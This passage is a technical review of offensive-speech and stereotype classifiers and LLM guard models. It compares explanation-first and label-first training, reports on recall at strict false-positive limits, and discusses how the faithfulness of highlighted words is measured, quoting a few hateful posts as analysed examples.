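On SBIC, adding human annotations to the labels raised Flan-T5-large's score by less than one point, while Fr-HARE raised it by 3.3 points. That was Fr-HARE's largest gain among the five models that Yang and colleagues trained, and the smallest was 1.1 points, for Flan-T5-small. Part of the difference arises because Flan-T5-large started from a lower score than Flan-T5-small when both were trained on labels alone.

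The gains on unseen datasets are larger, but on DynaHate they came with more wrong flags. Accuracy with Fr-HARE rose only from 64.4% to 68.1%, much less than F1. Together, the two measures imply that correct flags rose from about 37 to 48 in every 100 posts, while wrong flags rose by about 8. Yang and colleagues noticed the same tendency to over-flag in individual SBIC outputs. The HARE models were more sensitive to potentially hurtful subjects and flagged, for example, a joke about Alzheimer's disease that the annotators had considered inoffensive.

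Some of the explanations were wrong even when the label was right. One post misuses Nietzsche to disparage Black people. The Fr-HARE model correctly labelled it offensive but described Nietzsche as known for his role in the Holocaust, and the Co-HARE model placed him in the American Revolution. The models had already written the label, so neither error could have affected it. A model that writes the explanation first would have based its label partly on the false claim.

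Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no people rated the explanations, partly because the material is so offensive. They had GPT-4 rate them instead, although it tends to favour longer text. They also found that the small models lacked background knowledge and misjudged a post that alluded to a shooting.

### Explanations that feed into the label

In *HateCOT*, Nghiem and Daumé (2024) trained models to read a post and the definitions of the possible labels, write an explanation and then choose a label. They wanted a model that could adapt to a new definition of offensive speech from a few hundred examples, so they combined posts from eight existing datasets, including SBIC and ToxiGen. They gave GPT-3.5 each post with its correct label and any annotations about the target or the reason, and it wrote three explanations per post. This produced 52,137 training samples from about 17,400 posts.

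The researchers trained models on HateCOT and then on 256 samples per class from a new dataset. They compared the best of these models with the same model trained on the new dataset's full training set, using labels alone.

| Test data | HateCOT, then 256 per class (macro-F1) | All the data, labels only (macro-F1) | Share of the new data used with HateCOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 0.95 | 0.99 | 27% |
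| HateXplain | 0.64 | 0.72 | 6% |
| Implicit Hate, three classes | 0.66 | 0.64 | 7% |
| Implicit Hate, six types of hate | 0.56 | 0.38 | 57% |

HateCOT let the models do fairly well with little new data, and on Implicit Hate they beat full training. The HateCheck scores are weaker evidence, because its sentences come from templates that probably appear in both the training and test data. We also can't tell from the comparison how much the explanations helped, because the HateCOT models had seen thousands of extra posts and received definitions of the labels, while the comparison models had neither.

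The benefit of training on HateCOT also depended on model size. Without any examples from the new datasets, models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved at classification after the training, while those with 0.8 and 1.3 billion only learned to write explanations. Nghiem and Daumé lacked the resources to test larger models, and all of their data are in English.

*TARGE* (Hashir et al., 2025) also puts the explanation before the label but uses different models to produce each. Mistral-7B, used without further training, picks out the words and features that might make a post hateful. One encoder, DistilBERT, turns the post into a vector, and another, RoBERTa, does the same for Mistral's output. A small network takes both vectors and produces the label. In the formula, Mistral supplies p(explanation | text) and the other parts supply p(label | text, explanation). Training adjusts only the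 second factor, so errors in the labels are not used to improve Mistral's explanations.

TARGE had a higher F1 than DistilBERT alone on all three sets of posts:

| Posts | DistilBERT | TARGE |
|---|---|---|
| ETHOS (YouTube and Reddit) | 79.9 | 82.0 |
| HateXplain, Gab posts | 77.0 | 90.3 |
| HateXplain, Twitter posts | 51.9 | 63.0 |

The first gain is too small to mean much, since the ETHOS test set has only about 125 comments. The way TARGE screens out invented explanations may inflate the other two. The system compares Mistral's output with the words that HateXplain's annotators highlighted, and reruns Mistral if the two differ too much. If this loop also ran on the test posts, the classifier got indirect help from human annotators. A platform could not provide that help for new posts, and Hashir and colleagues list the dependence on human annotations as a limitation.

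### GuardReasoner

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied the explanation-first order to guard models. The model reads a user's prompt and a chatbot's reply, writes a few steps of reasoning and then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the chatbot refused.

The first stage of training uses 127,544 samples from four existing safety datasets. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for each sample from the prompt, the reply and the correct labels, using 3.6 steps on average. The loss is −log p(reasoning, labels | instruction, prompt, reply), so the model learns to write the reasoning and to derive the labels from it.

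The second stage concentrates on hard cases:

1. The model from the first stage answers each training sample several times, with some randomness.
2. If some of the answers are right and others wrong, the sample counts as hard. Three more models, trained on different parts of the data, help to find further hard samples.
3. The researchers pair one right answer with one wrong answer, each including its reasoning. This gave between 14,000 and 23,000 pairs, depending on the size of the model.
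4. The model trains on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely and the other less likely.

The loss for a pair is −α log σ(A − B). A is β times the log of the ratio of the right answer's current probability to its probability at the start of this stage, and B is the same quantity for the wrong answer. The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1 that increases with A − B, so the loss falls as the model comes to favour the right answer. The constant β is 0.01. The weight α ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for samples the model usually gets wrong.

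"Right" refers only to the labels. If the model reaches the correct labels through poor reasoning, this stage rewards the poor reasoning as well.

The largest version of GuardReasoner, with 8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 84 over the three tasks. The second stage contributed only 0.7 points of that. GPT-4o, when told to reason step by step, averaged 78.6, but the comparison is not quite fair because GPT-4o declined about 37% of the requests, and Liu and colleagues counted each of those as a verdict of "harmful" or "refused". Writing the reasoning made GuardReasoner slower. It produced about 260 tokens per case and took 36 milliseconds, compared with 17 tokens and 14 milliseconds for a version that gives only labels.

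Liu and colleagues credit the reasoning for much of the model's accuracy. Na later tested this claim by training the same kind of model without the reasoning. Developers have since continued to build both models that reason before giving the label and models that explain it afterward. *RSafe* (2025) describes a guard model that reasons first and learns to do so by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outputs. The model in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gives its verdict in the first token and explains it only if the operator wants an explanation. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) takes a third approach, in which the model reasons in hidden vectors instead of words. These vectors can influence the label, and the model turns them into text only on request.

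### A separate model that explains the label

Persona-L is a web tool that generates fictional profiles of people with Down syndrome for designers to consult. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* describes a stereotype detector that the tool's developers added to check every sentence it generates. Three encoders classify each sentence by vote as neutral or as containing a stereotype about gender, a profession or Down syndrome, and GPT-4 writes the reason for each flag. The tool highlights the flagged sentence and shows the reason with a confidence score, but leaves any rewording to the user.

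The developers trained the encoders on part of MGSD, the combination of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, plus roughly 500 sentences about Down syndrome that GPT-4 wrote by expanding on 30 examples. The three encoders together labelled 82% of the test sentences correctly. Their F1 for Down syndrome stereotypes was 99%, but only 34 test sentences were of this kind, and they came from the same 30 examples as the training sentences.

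GPT-4 cannot know why the encoders flagged a sentence, because it has no access to their weights, their vectors or which words affected their scores. Suppose the encoders flag "Maria is a nurse and loves her job". They might have reacted to the word "nurse" alone, or to the combination of a woman's name and a caring profession. GPT-4 would receive the same sentence and label in both cases, so it could not tell which had happened. It would probably write something about women and caring professions, which might sound sensible even if the encoders flag every sentence containing "nurse", including those about men.

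A label-first model has a slight advantage because the calculations behind its label remain available while it writes the explanation, so the explanation could in principle describe them. But training rewards the model for reproducing the explanations in the data, whether or not they match those calculations.

A separate explainer still has practical advantages. A developer can add one to any classifier without retraining it, and pays for an explanation only when the classifier flags something. The developer could also use GPT-4 to check the encoders' label by asking it whether the sentence contains a stereotype without revealing that label. The user would then know to look more closely at sentences where the two disagree.

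### Faults in the training explanations

HARE, HateCOT and GuardReasoner all train models on explanations written by a larger teacher model, so the trained models can also learn the teacher's mistakes. On SBIC's test posts, GPT-3.5 chose the correct label 80.1% of the time when it answered directly and only 73.5% when it reasoned step by step. Many of its explanations must therefore have supported the wrong label.

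HARE's filter removes those explanations, but the remaining ones are no longer a fair sample. Given GPT-3.5's accuracy and its F1 of 79.1, it must have correctly flagged about 50 of every 100 test posts and correctly passed about 23. If it did the same on the training posts, the filter would have kept roughly two explanations of offensive posts for every one of an inoffensive post. Hard negatives would have lost their explanations most often, because they are the inoffensive posts that a teacher is most likely to flag.

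The filter also checks only the label, not the argument. SBIC includes a joke that white people own pets because they can no longer own people. The annotators recorded the implied statement that Black people are inferior. GPT-3.5 also called the joke offensive, but partly for stereotyping white people. Yang and colleagues regard this as a useful second reading, but the annotators did not give that reason, and a model trained on it could mislead a moderator about which group is targeted.

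HateCOT and GuardReasoner give the teacher the label in advance to prevent wrong verdicts, but the teacher then has to justify the label even when it is wrong. HateCOT takes 7,239 of its samples from ToxiGen, and about half of these are probably labelled toxic. If about a third of that half is harmless, as human ratings of ToxiGen suggest, the teacher wrote more than 1,000 explanations for HateCOT of why a harmless statement is toxic. Nghiem and Daumé read 20 explanations from each source while refining their prompts, which is too few to catch such errors.

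Giving the teacher the label can also undermine the explanation-first order, because the teacher may reveal the label in its opening words, for example "The post demeans women by". In use, the trained model has to generate those opening words without being given the label. It may in effect choose the label there, so that the rest of the explanation only justifies that choice.

Negative samples usually have the thinnest explanations. The Social Bias Frames model had none to learn from because the explanation fields for these samples were empty. HARE's models do explain their negatives, but often by restating the post. For example, the Fr-HARE model wrote that both halves of a post about the English settlers who sailed to found Jamestown were neutral historical statements. Training on explanations like this does not teach a model the difference between a stereotype and a post that quotes one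 to reject it.

The training data also needs enough negatives. In trials for HateCOT, Nghiem and Daumé tested two training mixes, one with equal numbers of offensive and neutral samples and one with four times as many offensive samples as neutral ones. Average macro-F1 was 0.64 with the equal mix and 0.50 with the other. On HateCheck, which has many hard negatives, it was 0.88 and 0.57. They therefore used equal numbers in the final dataset. However, equal numbers do not make the explanations more informative. For "It's a myth that women can't drive", a useful explanation would be that the author repeats the claim to deny it. A developer could ask annotators to write explanations like this for the negatives that a detector most often flags by mistake.

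## Whether explaining improves detection

According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), writing an explanation before the label significantly improves the detection of subtle abuse. Its example is the post "He's one of those people", which contains no insult, so an ordinary classifier is likely to miss it. A model that first writes which group "those people" refers to and what the phrase implies about that group can use that inference when it chooses the label.

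Testing whether explaining improves detection requires two classifiers that have the same underlying model, training samples and training schedule, and differ only in whether they explain. Many published comparisons change several of these at once. If a new guard model that reasons beats an older one that doesn't, the cause could be the reasoning or better training data.

A researcher can remove the explanations from the training data to test whether training on them improves detection. The researcher can also make a model that was trained to explain answer directly, to test whether generating the explanation improves detection. The two tests can give different results because a model trained to reason first has not been trained to label directly.

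It is also hard to be sure that a general-purpose model asked for a direct answer gives one without reasoning first. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons left the model free to reason in writing even when the prompt asked for the answer alone. They therefore also forced direct answers, by beginning the answer for the model and cutting it short after a few words. The most accurate of their 36 models gained 2.7 points from reasoning over its requested direct answers, but 16.0 points over its forced ones. A comparison that only asks for a label can therefore hide most of the benefit of reasoning.

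### LeanGuard

Na trained two copies of each model on GuardReasoner's training corpus, which has both labels and written reasoning. One copy learned to write the reasoning and then the labels, while the other learned to write only the labels. Both copies went through the data once with the same settings. Na repeated every run three times and averaged F1 over three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals.

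| Model | Parameters | Reasoning, then labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | not applicable | 82.90 |

For Llama, the 0.07 difference is well within the variation between runs, which was up to 0.4. The released GuardReasoner-1B, which also went through the extra training on hard cases, scored 82.05, so the whole reasoning method gained about 0.6 points over a single pass on labels.

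T5 did much worse when it generated reasoning before predicting the label. Na suspects this is because T5 was trained to predict labels from correct reasoning, but in use it relies on its own reasoning, including any mistakes. Na therefore treats the T5 result only as supporting evidence.

LeanGuard, an encoder that gives only labels, had the highest score of the three. This shows that a small classifier without reasoning can match a larger one that reasons, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because LeanGuard's base model, ModernBERT, also has a different design and newer pretraining than Llama.

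Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the larger model's computation, but this assumes that the larger model processes the whole input again for every token of reasoning. Generative models normally store their earlier calculations and reuse them. For a 300-token input and 100 tokens of reasoning, a larger model that did this would do only about four times as much arithmetic as LeanGuard. The delay would still be considerable, because the model has to generate the tokens one after another.

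Na also trained the label-only models on data with some labels deliberately made wrong. LeanGuard's F1 fell from 83.04 with clean labels to 82.16 with 10% wrong and 80.56 with 30% wrong. The label-only T5 fell more, from 80.02 to 75.43. Na argues that reasoning would not help here, because a model tends to justify a wrong first answer. The test shows that LeanGuard tolerates wrong labels well, but Na did not train any reasoning model on them, so it doesn't show whether LeanGuard tolerates them better than a reasoning model would.

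### Whether the reasoning changes the verdict

Na made two measurements to find out why reasoning had so little effect. In one, the reasoning model reasoned through each input several times, and taking the majority verdict changed the result for only 5.08% of inputs. This shows that the verdicts are stable, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is useless, because the model could reach the same verdict each time and still need the reasoning to get there.

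The other measurement used the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each token. Na trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to recognise harmful cases from the hidden state just before the verdict, then applied it to states from earlier in the reasoning. The probe's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Na concludes that the model decides before it reasons, but an average can stay level while confidence rises for some inputs and falls for others, so this result does not establish the conclusion for individual inputs.

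Chegini and colleagues found larger changes. They cut off the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless user prompt, that probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. It also rose on average across the model's false positives, though this is partly a selection effect, since every false positive ends with a high probability by definition.

Comparing verdicts avoids that problem. When Llama-3-8B without safety training answered directly, it wrongly flagged 1,095 safe examples. With reasoning, it corrected 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 safe examples that it had previously passed. Its accuracy still fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, so it must also have missed many more unsafe examples. Reasoning can change a model's verdicts, but not always for the better. Na's model may have changed its verdicts less because it learned from explanations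 that GPT-4o wrote to fit a known label.

Na limits the claim to models trained on written reasoning and excludes those that use tools or a separate checking step. The paper's conclusion covers models of 1.24 and 3 billion parameters, but the only 3-billion-parameter model is the released GuardReasoner-3B, which scored 82.50 and has no label-only counterpart, so the controlled comparison doesn't cover that size. Na adds that the usual safety tests may be too easy for reasoning to help much, and expects it to help more with policies that take several steps to apply.

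### Recall when few false positives are acceptable

Chegini and colleagues instead removed the reasoning at test time. They trained Llama-3-8B on the GuardReasoner corpus, including its reasoning, then tested it both with written reasoning and when made to give the label immediately. They also ran both tests on eight models that had no safety training, three of which were built to reason by default. The table shows averages over nine test sets for the trained model and four of the others.

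| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Recall at 1% false positives, with reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, safety-trained | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |

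Reasoning raised accuracy for the trained model and for six of the eight others, usually by less than three points. But it lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate for all nine. At that rate, on a platform with 400 posts that should be flagged among 10,000, the trained model would catch about 160 of those without reasoning and 55 with it.

Part of the trained model's gain in accuracy with reasoning may come from the threshold of 0.5, which may suit one mode better than the other. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, accuracy was 81.4% with reasoning and 66.6% without, but AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was higher without reasoning (0.950 compared with 0.921). Choosing a separate threshold for the direct answers might therefore remove much of the accuracy gap.

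Reasoning harms recall because it pushes scores towards 0 or 1. Before it reasons, a model can give an ambiguous text a score of 0.6. Once it has written an argument that the text is unsafe, "unsafe" is almost the only label that fits the argument, and the score may be 0.99. If the argument is wrong, the false positive has the same score as a clearly unsafe text.

A strict threshold depends on differences among the highest scores. With reasoning, the trained model's false-positive rate at the ordinary threshold was 15.3%, so meeting the 1% limit means discarding about 14 of every 15 wrong flags. If the flagged texts were ranked at random, this would discard the same share of correct flags and cut recall from 76.9% to about 5%. Recall was actually 13.8%, so the scores still help separate correct flags from wrong ones, but much less than the scores without reasoning.

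Averaging a model's scores with and without reasoning can restore some of that order. Suppose a harmless text scores 0.99 with reasoning and 0.30 without, while a harmful one scores 0.99 and 0.80. Their averages are about 0.65 and 0.90, so a threshold can separate them. Averaging helped most clearly in a different task, detecting chatbot answers that their source documents do not support. On one such dataset, QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit was 70.6% with reasoning, 26.6% without, and 79.2% with the averaged scores.

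The results for safety were more mixed. Chegini and colleagues report averaged safety scores for five models. Three had their best recall with the average, and two did better without reasoning. One of those two, Qwen2.5-32B, had a recall of 33.0% with the average and 36.1% without reasoning. Averaging also requires the model to answer twice, so it doesn't save any of the computation that reasoning requires.

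Two other remedies were less effective. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one dataset, but direct answers still did better overall. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked poorly, because it gave many texts the same number. On several datasets, no threshold met the 1% limit without reducing recall to zero.

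Na found a similar gap at the same limit, where LeanGuard had a recall of 44.8% and a reasoning guard had 10.1%. Na compared two different kinds of model, whereas Chegini and colleagues compared each model with itself, so their result is better evidence that reasoning causes the gap. They acknowledge that they tested a limited set of models and kept the prompts fixed.

### Arguing both sides before deciding

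Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, suggest that the problem may be the kind of reasoning that guard models learn. A teacher model that already knows the label writes an argument for one side only. Their model, ARBITER, instead argues both sides:

1. It writes the strongest case that the prompt is safe, in at most 24 tokens.
2. It writes the strongest case that the prompt is unsafe, also in at most 24 tokens.
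3. It compares the two in at most 40 tokens.
4. It names the winner, then gives the final label and the words that make an unsafe prompt unsafe.

The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote its own training examples of this reasoning without seeing the correct label. Islam and colleagues also changed the loss to stop long reasoning from outweighing the label. ARBITER's loss averages over the label and the reasoning separately, then adds the two averages with weights of 1 for the label and 0.1 for the reasoning.

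When trained and tested on the same dataset, ARBITER scored 89.10 on WildGuardMix and 82.30 on ToxicChat, the highest of the models compared. But it beat the next best by only 0.08 and 0.09 points, less than its own scores varied between runs. On a third dataset, AEGIS 2.0, ARBITER scored 87.23, while an encoder that highlights words but writes no reasoning scored 87.54.

In a more useful experiment, Islam and colleagues varied the reasoning and the loss but kept the base model the same. They trained each version separately on each of the three datasets and tested it on all three, which gives nine scores per version. The table shows the averages.

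| What the model learned to write | Ordinary loss | Loss averaged by part |
|---|---|---|
| Label and highlighted words only | 78.3 | not reported |
| Ordinary reasoning first | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| Both sides, then a comparison (ARBITER) | 73.4 | 79.9 |

With the ordinary loss, adding reasoning lowered F1 in 17 of 18 comparisons. With the new loss, ARBITER beat the model without reasoning in eight of nine, by an average of about 1.5 points. This doesn't show that reasoning alone caused the gain, because the model without reasoning wasn't trained with the new loss. The new loss might have improved that model too, since its output also contains highlighted words and formatting.

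ARBITER's label does not always follow from its written reasoning. Two annotators read its reasoning for 200 prompts and found that the comparison supported the correct side in about 80% of them. The same version's error rates on the full AEGIS test set imply that about 86% of its final labels were right. The model must therefore sometimes reach the right label despite a wrong comparison. Reasoning also made it about ten times slower, at 0.664 seconds per prompt compared with 0.067 for a model without reasoning.

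### Learning from reasoning without writing it

Other developers have tried to keep the benefits of training on reasoning without having the model write it out. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) first trained their model, CoLaGuard, to write out its reasoning. They then replaced the written steps one at a time with hidden vectors that the model feeds back into itself. The finished model computes six such vectors and then gives its labels.

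| Model | F1 | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B, written reasoning | 83.77 | 4,408 ms |
| CoLaGuard-8B, six hidden steps | 83.78 | 342 ms |
| CoLaGuard-8B, hidden steps removed in use | 80.92 | 236 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, labels only | 75.55 | 111 ms |

CoLaGuard matched GuardReasoner while running 12.9 times faster, which is good evidence that a guard model does not need to write out its reasoning. The evidence that it needs reasoning at all is weaker. CoLaGuard's 8.2-point lead over Llama Guard 3 may be only partly due to reasoning, because the two models had different training data. Removing the hidden steps lowered F1 by 2.9 points, but the model had been trained to use those steps, so the drop might have been smaller if it had been trained without them. CoLaGuard was not compared with the same base model trained on the same samples using labels alone, a comparison Na made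 with a smaller model.

LR-Guard, the model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, learns from ARBITER. It has 32 special input tokens: eight for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and 16 for the comparison. Training makes the hidden vectors at these tokens resemble ARBITER's vectors for the same stages. LR-Guard processes all 32 in one pass, so it doesn't have to produce them one after another as CoLaGuard does.

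LR-Guard beat ARBITER in six of nine combinations of training and test data, but its average lead was only about 0.2 points. It was also faster. With one prompt at a time, LR-Guard took 505 milliseconds to produce the label and highlighted words, compared with 9,821 for ARBITER, which made it 19.4 times as fast. With batches of 50, it was 10.9 times as fast. LR-Guard can also write out its reasoning on request, but it does so after making the decision.

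The researchers tested whether the hidden vectors affect the decision by replacing one prompt's vectors with another's. Vectors from a prompt with the same label raised confidence in the correct label on average, and vectors from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered it. The vectors therefore influence the decision, but they would do so even if they only carried forward a decision the model had made while reading the prompt.

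### Why HARE gained and LeanGuard did not

Like Na, Yang and colleagues compared models trained with and without explanations, but they found gains. HARE's explanations raised F1 for all five models on both SBIC and Implicit Hate, a dataset of tweets. The gains on Implicit Hate were 1.3 to 4.9 points. There are several possible reasons why these results differ from Na's.

HARE's models write the label before the explanation, so explanations can help them only during training. Na's models write the reasoning first, so mistakes in the reasoning can affect the label.

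The T5 results are the best evidence that the order of label and explanation matters. Na's T5-base lost seven points when it was trained to give its reasoning before the label. Flan-T5-base, which is similar in size and design, gained about 1.8 points on SBIC with HARE's explanations, which come after the label.

The order of the label and explanation may also affect how much a model learns from each label. A label-first model has to predict the label from the post alone. During training, a model that reasons first sees the teacher's explanation before it predicts the label, and that explanation usually reveals the label. The model can therefore reduce its loss by using the explanation, without learning much about the post. This account fits the results, but the two studies also used different data, and neither trained the same model in both orders.

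**Model size** is unlikely to be the reason, because both studies used small models. HARE's largest had 780 million parameters, between the sizes of Na's T5 and Llama models. Larger models also do not clearly benefit more from reasoning first, since doing so lowered ARBITER's scores with the ordinary loss even at 8 billion parameters.

ARBITER's results show that long reasoning can outweigh the label in the training loss, which may have held back Na's reasoning models. But HARE's models improved with explanations that were also long, so the loss could explain part of the difference, though probably only in combination with the order.

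Yang and colleagues and Na both compared each model with a label-only version of itself. CoLaGuard was compared with Llama Guard 3, which differs from it in more than reasoning, and this helps explain why CoLaGuard's gain appears so much larger.

HARE's label-only models may also have been poorly trained. On SBIC, the label-only Flan-T5-large scored 82.8, lower than the much smaller Flan-T5-small at 84.1. This suggests that the larger model overfit, learning details of the training posts that don't carry over to new ones. Explanations may have helped by giving it more to learn. HARE also used several explanations per post, so the models trained on them may have seen each label more often.

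Explanations have also improved training on a task unrelated to hate speech. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), a Mistral model learned to rate how natural a text sounds. Adding explanations to one of its training datasets lowered the average error on five of seven test sets. At least some of HARE's gain could therefore come from richer training data in general, not from anything specific to stereotypes.

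HARE's datasets contain many posts that only imply something hateful, whereas Na's tests cover harmful requests of all kinds, such as for help with violence or fraud. Explanations may help more when the meaning is implied. If so, the two results do not conflict, and HARE's is more relevant to stereotype detection.

### Tests on implied hate and stereotypes

*SoftHateBench* (2026) offers some support for the idea that explaining improves detection. The benchmark contains hostile messages worded to comply with platform rules. In one test, Qwen3-4B detected 23.0% of the messages when it saw only the text, and 92.4% when it also received the unstated premise that connects the text to its hostile conclusion. But the researchers supplied the premise, which revealed much of the answer, so the result doesn't show that the model could have inferred the premise by itself.

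The results are less encouraging when models have to do their own reasoning. In Yang and colleagues' 2023 tests of GPT-3.5 without further training, step-by-step reasoning lowered F1 on SBIC from 81.8 to 79.1 but raised it on Implicit Hate from 65.7 to 67.2. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show that reasoning does not always improve detection, even when the meaning is implied.

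*GMP* (2026), a newer test of moderation under explicit rules, also found that reasoning hurt performance. GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-v3.1, whose reasoning can be switched on and off, both did worse with it on, and DeepSeek's macro-F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.47. The researchers suspect that long reasoning leads a model away from the literal rules, but they did not test this. The result counts against Na's expectation that reasoning would help with complicated policies, though two models are too few to settle the question.

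Most tests of guard models combine stereotypes with many other harms in one score, so their results do not isolate the effect of reasoning on stereotype detection. WildGuardMix, however, has a separate category for social stereotypes and unfair discrimination. ARBITER's F1 in that category was 86.6, its lowest of the 14, compared with 100 for toxic language and hate speech. Stereotypes are therefore difficult to detect even for a model that argues both sides. Islam and colleagues do not report category scores for the version without reasoning, so whether reasoning helps with stereotypes is unknown.

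A platform could test whether explaining improves detection by training three versions of the same model on its own labelled posts: one on labels alone, one on labels followed by explanations, and one on explanations followed by labels. All three would need the same number of training steps and the same total weight on the label in the loss. The platform could then compare their recall on stereotyped posts at the highest false-positive rate it can accept, using a test set with plenty of hard negatives.

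## Checking whether an explanation is accurate and faithful

Suppose a classifier flags the post "Muslims are all terrorists" and explains that the post accuses every Muslim of terrorism. The explanation describes the post correctly, and most readers would find it convincing. But if the classifier also flags "Muslims are my neighbours" with almost the same score, then the word "Muslims" was enough to produce the flag, and the accusation of terrorism made almost no difference.

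An explanation can pass or fail on three separate points:

- accuracy: whether it describes the text correctly
- plausibility: whether it looks right to people
- faithfulness: whether it reflects what produced the label

The explanation of the terrorism post is accurate and plausible but not faithful. If the classifier highlighted only "Muslims" in the post about neighbours, the highlight would be faithful but implausible, and a developer could use it to see what to fix. Researchers can check accuracy by comparing the explanation with the post, and plausibility by asking people. To check faithfulness, they have to run experiments on the classifier, because they can't tell from the explanation alone what the classifier computed.

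### Overlap, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most measures for highlighted words compare a model's highlights with those of human annotators. For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues chose 253 of 621 crowd workers after a trial round. Three workers labelled each post. Two or three workers, not always the same ones, then highlighted words in each post that a majority had labelled hateful or offensive. The model's highlights are its five highest-scoring tokens, since annotators marked about that many.

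Suppose the annotators mark "immigrants", "parasites", "go" and "home" in the post "Immigrants are parasites and should all go home", and the model marks "immigrants", "are", "parasites", "should" and "all". They share two words out of the seven that either marked, so the intersection over union (IOU) is 2/7, or 0.29. HateXplain counts a match only if the IOU exceeds 0.5, and IOU-F1 is the F1 of these matches. Token-F1 instead gives credit for each shared word. Precision is 2/5 and recall is 2/4, so token-F1 is 0.44.

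Neither score involves the classifier's probabilities, so both measure only plausibility. For faithfulness, Mathew and colleagues use two differences in probability:

comprehensiveness = p(label | post) − p(label | post without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(label | post) − p(label | highlighted words only)

Suppose another model highlights "immigrants" and "parasites" in the same post.

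| Input | Probability of "hateful" |
|---|---|
| Immigrants are parasites and should all go home | 0.90 |
| are and should all go home | 0.30 |
| Immigrants parasites | 0.85 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, which is high, so the label depended heavily on the highlighted words. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A low value is better because it means the highlighted words nearly reproduce the score by themselves. Sufficiency can be negative if the other words lower the score.

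Both measures can mislead. If a post contains two slurs and either one is enough for a flag, removing one hardly changes the probability, even though the classifier used both. "Are and should all go home" is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop may come from the text being strange. Taking five words out of an eight-word post will usually change the score a lot, whichever five they are.

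### Highlights that match people's

On HateXplain, accurate classifiers did not produce the most human-like highlights. The table combines results from Mathew and colleagues with results for Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), a later method from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025). Attention weights are numbers inside the network that control how much each token contributes to the vector for another token. LIME deletes random sets of words, records how the score changes, and fits a simple sum with one weight per word.

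| Classifier | Source of highlights | Macro-F1 | IOU-F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | Attention | 0.674 | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, trained on annotators' highlights | Attention | 0.687 | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, trained on annotators' highlights | LIME | 0.687 | 0.112 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| BiRNN (an older network), trained on annotators' highlights | Attention | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
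| SRA | Attention | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

The two BERT rows in the middle use the same classifier and labels and differ only in the highlighting method, yet comprehensiveness is 0.424 with attention and 0.500 with LIME. A low score can therefore result from a poor method of finding the important words.

SRA adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the attention weights differ from the annotators' marks. Compared with Mathew and colleagues' way of training attention, this raised overlap from 0.120 to 0.539. Of the two measures of faithfulness, sufficiency improved but comprehensiveness stayed about the same.

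BERT's design may explain why overlap can rise so far without comprehensiveness rising too. The version in these tests has 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights each, 144 in all, and the main SRA experiments apply the penalty to just one set. Training can make that set give more weight to the words people would mark while the other 143 still influence the label in other ways.

*Disagreeing Rationales* offers further evidence that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. It compares about ten versions of two training methods, one of them SRA, on HateXplain. Versions whose highlights ranked words more like people did tended to have slightly lower comprehensiveness (a correlation of −0.28) and worse sufficiency (0.57). On Portuguese comments, both correlations were close to zero. Ten versions are too few to show that the two properties conflict, but the results don't suggest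 that making highlights more human-like makes them more faithful.

### When annotators mark different words

Overlap scores assume that there is a correct set of words to mark. *Disagreeing Rationales* measures how much annotators agree on that set, and reports an average IOU of 0.35 on the English posts and 0.67 on the Portuguese comments. The English average is below the 0.5 that a model needs for a match, so many annotators would fail the test if scored against one another. Part of the gap between the languages may be because the English posts had three annotators and the Portuguese comments had two.

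The paper gives the example of an English post that attacks people who support "illegal immigration and islamic culture refugees".

| Annotator | Label | Words marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hateful | illegal, immigration, islamic, liberal, progressives, globalists |
| 2 | Offensive | immigration, islamic, culture, refugees, idiot, liberal, progressives, globalists |
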